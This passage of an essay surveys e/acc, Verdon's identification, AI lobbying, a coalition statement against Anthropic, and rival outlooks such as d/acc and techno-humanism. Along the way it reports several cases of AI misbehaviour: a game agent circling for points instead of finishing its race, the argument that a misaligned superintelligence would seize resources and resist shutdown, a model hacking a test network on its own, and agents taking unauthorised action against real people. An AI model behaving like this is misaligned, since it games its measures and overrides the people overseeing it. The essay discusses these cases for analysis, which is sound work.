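Here S is the entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If S is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. This helps explain why smoke and ash never turn back into a log. But the formula compares a process with its reversal, which doesn't imply that the future with the most entropy is the most likely. Producing entropy quickly also doesn't require intelligence, since a wildfire can release in an afternoon energy that a forest took a century to store.

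Jezos and bayeslord could reply that, over a long enough period, an intelligent civilisation will reach far more energy than any fire can, because most energy lies beyond the solar system. But this assumes the civilisation survives long enough to get there, which people worried about existential risk doubt.

Even if the physics were right, it wouldn't establish what anyone should do. A reader made this point under the post by imagining a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but refuses, explaining that the universe wills her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger living things. The biology is accurate, but it gives no reason to let her die. To get from "the universe tends towards X" to "we ought to promote X", e/acc needs a further premise that X is good.

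The most defensible version of e/acc openly states the premise that intelligence and consciousness are valuable and that growth is the best way to spread them. Critics can then ask whose consciousness counts. The *Notes* express "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist who expects minds to move to other materials. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* rejects the accusation that he doesn't care about consciousness. It argues that the disagreement depends instead on his claim that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. If he is wrong, competition could fill the universe with capable machines that experience nothing. The *Notes* support the claim only with a general appeal to thermodynamics and evolution.

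The charge of anti-human origins therefore applies better to e/acc than to the manifesto. The *Notes* also credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and contain no promise that the machine will keep working for humans.

Their case against regulation relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. They argue that regulation slows progress by reducing variety. This is a good reason to let companies try many designs for a battery or a tutoring app, because the failures do limited damage and others learn from them. The argument is weak where one failure could kill everyone, because selection only improves a population if some of it survives.

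### Verdon, "decel" and "doomer"

Beff Jezos stayed anonymous until December 2023, when Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* identified him as Guillaume Verdon. Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer, had founded the AI hardware start-up Extropic in 2022. Forbes matched details Jezos had shared about himself to public facts about Verdon. A forensic analyst also compared recordings of the two and found it nearly three million times more likely that Jezos was Verdon than anyone else. Verdon then confirmed it. Forbes said his growing influence made his identity a matter of public interest, while others called the article doxing. The identification also revealed that Jezos had a financial interest in rapid AI growth, since his company makes AI hardware.

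By then the label had spread well beyond its founders. Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among the technology figures who backed e/acc, and some supporters added "e/acc" to their profile names. They called their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists", which echoes the insult "incel". "Doomer" is an older word that people used in the 2000s for those who expected oil shortages to bring down civilisation. It later came to mean someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Studio Dirt recorded "safetycels", for people who put safety first, and a joke that such labels were "pronouns for tech people".

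The labels reached a wider audience through the crisis at OpenAI, as Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* recounts. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Many people online described the episode as a fight between accelerationists and decels, partly because two of the directors had links to effective altruism.

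That description was a poor fit for the people involved. Altman, the supposed accelerationist, had signed a statement in May warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, had called for slower AI development, which made him a "decel" in this account. But Shear said he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The labels made a dispute about trust and control of the company look like one about how fast to develop AI.

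### What a single scale hides

People who see the same danger in AI can disagree about how fast to develop it. Placing people on a scale from optimist to doomer hides this disagreement because it groups fear of disaster with wanting to slow down, and everyone else with wanting to speed up. Suppose two engineers both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One wants a two-year pause because she thinks more safety research would cut the risk to 5%. The other wants her company to hurry because she expects a careless rival to take the lead during a pause, which would raise the risk to 20%.

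The direction of progress matters as well as its speed. A biologist may want AI to design vaccines as quickly as possible but also want strict limits on AI that can design viruses, so she has no single answer to whether AI should go faster or slower. People who want rapid progress may also disagree about control. Some would let anyone download the most powerful models, while others would leave them with a few closely supervised companies. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc focuses on direction and control, and the investor Reid Hoffman sorts people into four groups instead of two.

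Even e/acc's founders don't fit neatly on the scale. Bayeslord, one of them, complained about posts claiming that e/acc opposed work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He called "reliability engineering" valuable and said he wanted only the "apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### From labels to lobbying

In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Horowitz, turned these ideas into a political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda*. The agenda defines Little Tech as start-ups and calls bad government policy the greatest threat to them. It is more about control than speed. It repeats Andreessen's complaint about regulatory capture, and the two men promise to support or oppose politicians "regardless of party" and of their views on other issues.

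The agenda is more careful than the manifesto in some ways. It partly credits long-term government investment in science for America's lead in technology. It also notes that productivity now grows more slowly than it did before the 1970s, despite fifty years of computers and the internet. Andreessen and Horowitz treat this slowdown as a sign of stagnation, but it is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's claim that the techno-capital machine "spirals continuously upward".

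Later that month both men said they would support Donald Trump for president, citing his positions on cryptocurrency, AI and taxes. That was consistent with a promise to judge politicians only on technology. But in October Horowitz told staff that he would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a personal friend.

Their side gained a lot when Trump won. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and Sriram Krishnan, a partner at a16z, became a White House adviser on AI. But a16z had supported a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99–1 to drop it in July 2025. The following month the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour lighter regulation. In December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. An executive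 order can't repeal those laws, so at the start of 2026 the firm still needed Congress or the courts to act.

Supporting a politician on one issue also helps him carry out his other policies. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. Google can afford the fee far more easily than a start-up can. Andreessen's manifesto had also praised technology as the work of "a virtual United Nations of talent".

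Ezra Klein had warned in 2023 that this style of politics would backfire because contempt for much of society would turn people against growth. He called it "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" (Fortune, 2023). The Senate vote fits his prediction but doesn't confirm it, since senators also had ordinary reasons to protect their states' powers.

### An alliance against Anthropic

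In late 2026, people from the opposing camps still joined in criticizing Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Verdon signed it, as did Steven Pinker, one of the best-known defenders of progress. Other signatories included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

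Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". The signatories could agree on the statement partly because of its wording. It accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as a complaint about rules that hurt smaller competitors. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center's own complaint was that Anthropic had lobbied to *weaken* safety bills. The center also objected that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a complaint that opponents of pauses would be unlikely to share. But someone who wants fast progress can object to one company controlling it, or to a company advertising caution that it doesn't practise.

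Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for careful developers to lead. That is a serious defence if the company is more careful than its rivals and can influence them. But if every developer believes this about itself, the result is the kind of race that Land thought nobody could stop.

The dispute has blurred the labels further. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company that was built around the fear that AI could end humanity and is now losing allies in the safety movement. Some critics in that movement call Anthropic's early researchers "moderate accelerationists", which groups them with Verdon, who signed the statement against Anthropic.

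## Rival forms of techno-optimism: the AGI exception, d/acc and techno-humanism

Some people whom accelerationists call doomers are enthusiastic about most technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for a worldwide ban on building superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they say in *Are you anti-technology?*, on the book's website, that they champion nuclear power, the enhancement of human intelligence, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They also think industrialisation was worth the lung cancer that London's coal smoke caused.

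### Optimism about everything except AGI

Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for superintelligence because of what they call "scope". They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a mad invention, and they accept some harm to bystanders. But they don't think anyone should gamble with the whole human species, especially when the odds are bad. Königs's 80/20 example rests on the same concern.

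The writer Zvi Mowshowitz holds a similar view. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress*, an August 2023 episode of the podcast EconTalk, he blamed the shallow debate about extinction on the assumption that everyone must be either for or against technological progress.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is harder to classify. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he published in October 2025, he called himself both "a true technology optimist" and "deeply afraid". By optimism he mostly meant that he expected AI to become far more capable, a view that someone who expects a catastrophe can share. He was also hopeful that people can make AI work for them, though he said success isn't certain.

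Clark's speech makes half of the case for the exception, that advanced AI isn't just another tool. He says developers grow these systems more than they design them, and don't fully understand the result. In 2016 he and Dario Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described an AI agent that was supposed to race a boat in a video game. It never finished the race, because it found it could score more by circling through the same targets, hitting walls and catching fire. Clark thinks today's language models have the same problem, because developers still train them on imperfect measures of what people want.

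The other half is that there may be no second try after a first failure, whereas engineers can normally learn from accidents. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain network Ethereum, explains the danger in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a superintelligent system with the wrong goal would have reasons to take resources from people and stop them from switching it off. A pandemic or a nuclear war would probably leave survivors to rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence might not.

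This last step assumes that the first serious failure comes from a system strong enough to defeat everyone. If weaker systems fail first, people get warnings. The exception is more convincing to anyone who expects AI to improve very suddenly, or who doubts that companies would stop after a warning.

One objection is that earlier alarms, such as Ehrlich's predictions of famine, were mostly wrong. Yudkowsky also once predicted that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010, according to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. That is a good reason to distrust his dates, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because nobody would be left to record a prediction of extinction that came true. Buterin agrees that pessimists about ordinary inventions have been wrong on balance, but he compares AI surpassing humans to humans surpassing monkeys.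 A few loose analogies can't establish a probability either, so both sides have to argue about how AI systems behave.

Another objection is that if AI can replace human labour, it will eventually drive nearly all growth, so a person who supports every technology except AI will end up opposing most progress. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes this argument and compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880. The essay is right that stopping AI sacrifices more as more progress depends on it. But a permanent ban sacrifices far more than a delay, and most people who want a pause would still allow existing systems to spread. One reader replied that robots built on 2027-level AI could keep the economy growing by more than 5% a year. The author doubted this, partly because limits on chips would slow robotics too.

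The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, change is still faster than in any earlier period of history, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Although a scenario is not evidence, this one shows that someone can want slower AI without wanting stagnation. The economist Charles Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). If he is right, a short delay would do less harm than the electricity comparison suggests.

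*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* also denies that human extinction would be the end of everything that matters. It predicts peaceful coexistence with AI, but argues that farming also destroyed the world of many hunter-gatherers and that later generations are glad of the result. The hunter-gatherers who died had good reason to resist, though, and people alive today are in the same position.

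### What a year's delay costs

Andreessen calls deaths from delayed AI "a form of murder" without asking what the delay might buy. A simple calculation compares the two. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would cost 6 million lives that it could have saved. With 8.2 billion people alive, the cut in extinction risk that would balance this is:

6 million / 8.2 billion = 0.07%, or 0.07 percentage points

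If the extra year reduced the risk from 10% to 9.9%, it would save 8.2 million lives on average, which would justify the delay. The calculation includes only people alive today and weights every death equally, regardless of age. It also assumes that the extra year would make AI safer, which it might not do if companies used it to build larger systems in secret.

The figure of 6 million is only an illustration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all those deaths at once, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to make up for them. If we count 100 billion future people as well as those alive now, a cut of less than 0.006 points would make up for 6 million deaths.

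Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that it kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

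This holds for any risk below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the enormous gain in lifespan, and would fall to 33% if success added only 20 years.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, though it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He also suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But this model assumes a constant death rate. For people to live an average of 40 more years, that rate must be 2.5% a year, or about 205 million deaths annually, more than three times the real number. If Bostrom uses that rate to calculate his waiting times, he overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

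The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objects that Bostrom leaves out consent. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a thousand-year life, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A defender of speed can answer that people with fatal diseases haven't agreed to wait either. It is harder to answer his other objection, that many people care about what happens after they die and Bostrom's calculation ignores future generations. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and cites his own earlier work showing that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count.

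Some accelerationists defend the narrower view. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) bases its case largely on faster medicine and greater prosperity for billions of people alive now. Even on that view, delay is worthwhile if it makes AI safe quickly enough. The disagreement is mostly about how much safer a year's delay would make AI, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

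### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin, who published his essay six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, agrees with much of it. He thinks that technology has done far more good than harm, and that delaying most of it by even ten years would do great harm. But he argues that people have to choose the direction of progress, because maximising profit won't automatically lead to the right one.

His evidence comes from environmental problems. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. A company that gave up those chemicals on its own would have paid the whole cost and received a tiny share of the benefit. Decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to fund research, and solar panels became cheap. New technology solved these problems, as Andreessen would expect, but only because people deliberately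 worked towards a solution.

Buterin calls his programme d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. It builds on differential technology development, an idea from effective altruism that means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin adds the political argument that people need a powerful protector when attack is easy, and may then be ruled by that protector, whereas easy defence lets them govern themselves, as the Swiss have done with the protection of their mountains.

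He divides defence into four areas. Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. Biological defence includes air filters, early detection of epidemics, and vaccines that any country can make. Cyber defence protects computers and includes cryptography that lets people prove they are citizens without revealing their names. Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is. His example is Community Notes on Twitter, which favours corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve.

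These measures wouldn't stop a superintelligence, and Buterin distrusts the usual plan for a single, closely supervised project to build one. He ran nine online polls asking whether people would rather let one organisation have advanced AI ten years early or delay it by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven by at least two to one. The samples were small, and followers of a blockchain founder are probably unusually suspicious of central power, so the polls are weak evidence about the general public.

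He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, since one might improve itself and pull ahead. Even friendly superintelligences might leave humans as "pets". He would prefer that people merge with AI, starting with tools that involve the user at every step, then moving to brain–computer interfaces and perhaps eventually to uploading minds to computers.

Buterin's own reasoning counts against this answer. He argues that humans can't stay in charge of much faster machines, because civilisations that let the machines decide would outcompete the rest. The same competition would favour machines without a slow human brain attached. Uploading might remove that disadvantage, but only if it arrived before superintelligence.

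Timing is also the main objection to d/acc as a whole. Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his plan might work with fifty years to prepare, but not if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he called this the most compelling argument against his essay and proposed two policies. He would start with legal liability, so that people who use, offer or build AI pay for the damage it does. If that weren't enough, he would create a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for all the chips or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army.

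Liability is useful for ordinary harms, but it can't deter an army that is above the law, or compensate anyone after an extinction. The chip scheme is more powerful, but it is in tension with Buterin's dislike of central control, because any one of the three bodies could halt the world's largest AI systems, or threaten to, by refusing to sign. He argues that this power could only stop everyone equally. He describes both policies as stopgaps, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what needs a supercomputer today.

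Buterin has kept the same priorities since then. In February 2026 he warned against the "unchecked speed" of AGI development and proposed using Ethereum to make AI more decentralised and easier to verify, as Coinspeaker (2026) reported. In April he debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, on whether anyone can steer AI progress. The a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises Buterin's position as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and a loss of control.

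### Does AI help attackers or defenders?

d/acc depends on being able to tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Buterin admits that some fall on both sides, and AI that finds flaws in software is an important example. An attacker uses a flaw to break in, and a defender finds the same flaw in order to fix it.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, describes a test of whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the fastest took just over five hours and about $50 of computing. The result shows that skilled attacks are becoming cheap, but not that a member of the public could use the model to rob a well-defended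 bank, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Defenders can use the same skills. In July the AI Security Institute described using leading models to look for security mistakes in its own research platform. The British government is also trying out such models in its cyber defence, according to DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026). Defenders can inspect their own code and test it before release, which gives them some advantages. But they have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one.

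Much therefore depends on who gets a new model first and how quickly they act. The institute found that the best freely downloadable models had the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Attackers can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so if the gap is four months, a hospital that takes six months to fix its systems could be exposed for two. The institute cautions that open models may not match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

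Giving defenders early access would help and would fit the defensive part of d/acc. But it would also let a company or government decide who counts as a defender, and Buterin wants to avoid that kind of central power. His liability proposal avoids some of this conflict. If an electricity company had to pay when an AI took over its computers and caused a disaster, it would have a strong reason to secure them, and no one would have to choose which companies to trust.

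### *Superagency* and techno-humanism

LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the writer Greg Beato favour wide access to AI in their book *Superagency* (2025). They sort people into four groups by their views on AI. Doomers fear that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Gloomers worry more about immediate harms, such as lost jobs and disinformation, and want strict rules. Zoomers expect the benefits to far exceed the harms and want little regulation. Bloomers, the group Hoffman and Beato belong to, are optimistic but want the public to help shape AI by using it.

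Their method is iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model widely, learns from how people use and misuse it, and improves the next version. They compare AI with cars, which gave ordinary people more freedom and became safer through decades of use. They call it "superagency" when so many people gain new abilities from AI that even those who don't use it benefit.

The method works well when failures are visible, limited and reversible. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, users complain and the company can correct it. The method works less well for a downloadable model that helps criminals, because nobody can recall the copies. Harm can also come before release. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. The institute published its findings and tightened its security, so people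 learned from the failure, but careful public release could not have prevented it.

Critics of Hoffman can also point to his interests, since he helped fund OpenAI and co-founded another AI company, Inflection. Those interests don't refute his case for wide access, but they are a reason to ask whose agency grows. A translator may gain a useful assistant and lose most of her clients to the same software. The four groups also leave out people whose outlook varies by technology. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, are doomers about superintelligence but sound more like zoomers about nuclear power.

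Hoffman and Beato recommend using a "techno-humanist compass" to steer technology towards greater human agency. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, uses the term for a philosophy in *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, which he began publishing in instalments in 2024. He argues that technology and growth are good because they improve human lives, not as ends in themselves. That separates him from the founders of e/acc, who profess no particular loyalty to biological life. In 2021 he called himself a "proud solutionist", adopting Morozov's insult as a name for people who take problems seriously and believe they can solve them.

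Other writers use "techno-humanism" differently. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* presents it as an update to Andreessen's outlook. The essay compares techno-optimism to early economic theories that suited their time but later misled people, and argues that technology has become too powerful for techno-optimism in its simple form. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had earlier used the word for the hope of upgrading human minds. That meaning is closer to Buterin's plan to merge with AI.

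Most of these writers judge technology by what it does for people, but well-being and agency can conflict. Suppose an AI system makes better decisions than a patient about her diet, medicines and money. She may live longer if she always follows its advice, but have less and less say in her own life. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026), Buterin discusses the risks of relying too much on AI and favours "sanctuary technology", which protects people without taking away their freedom. A techno-humanist who cared mainly about health might tell the patient to follow the advice anyway.
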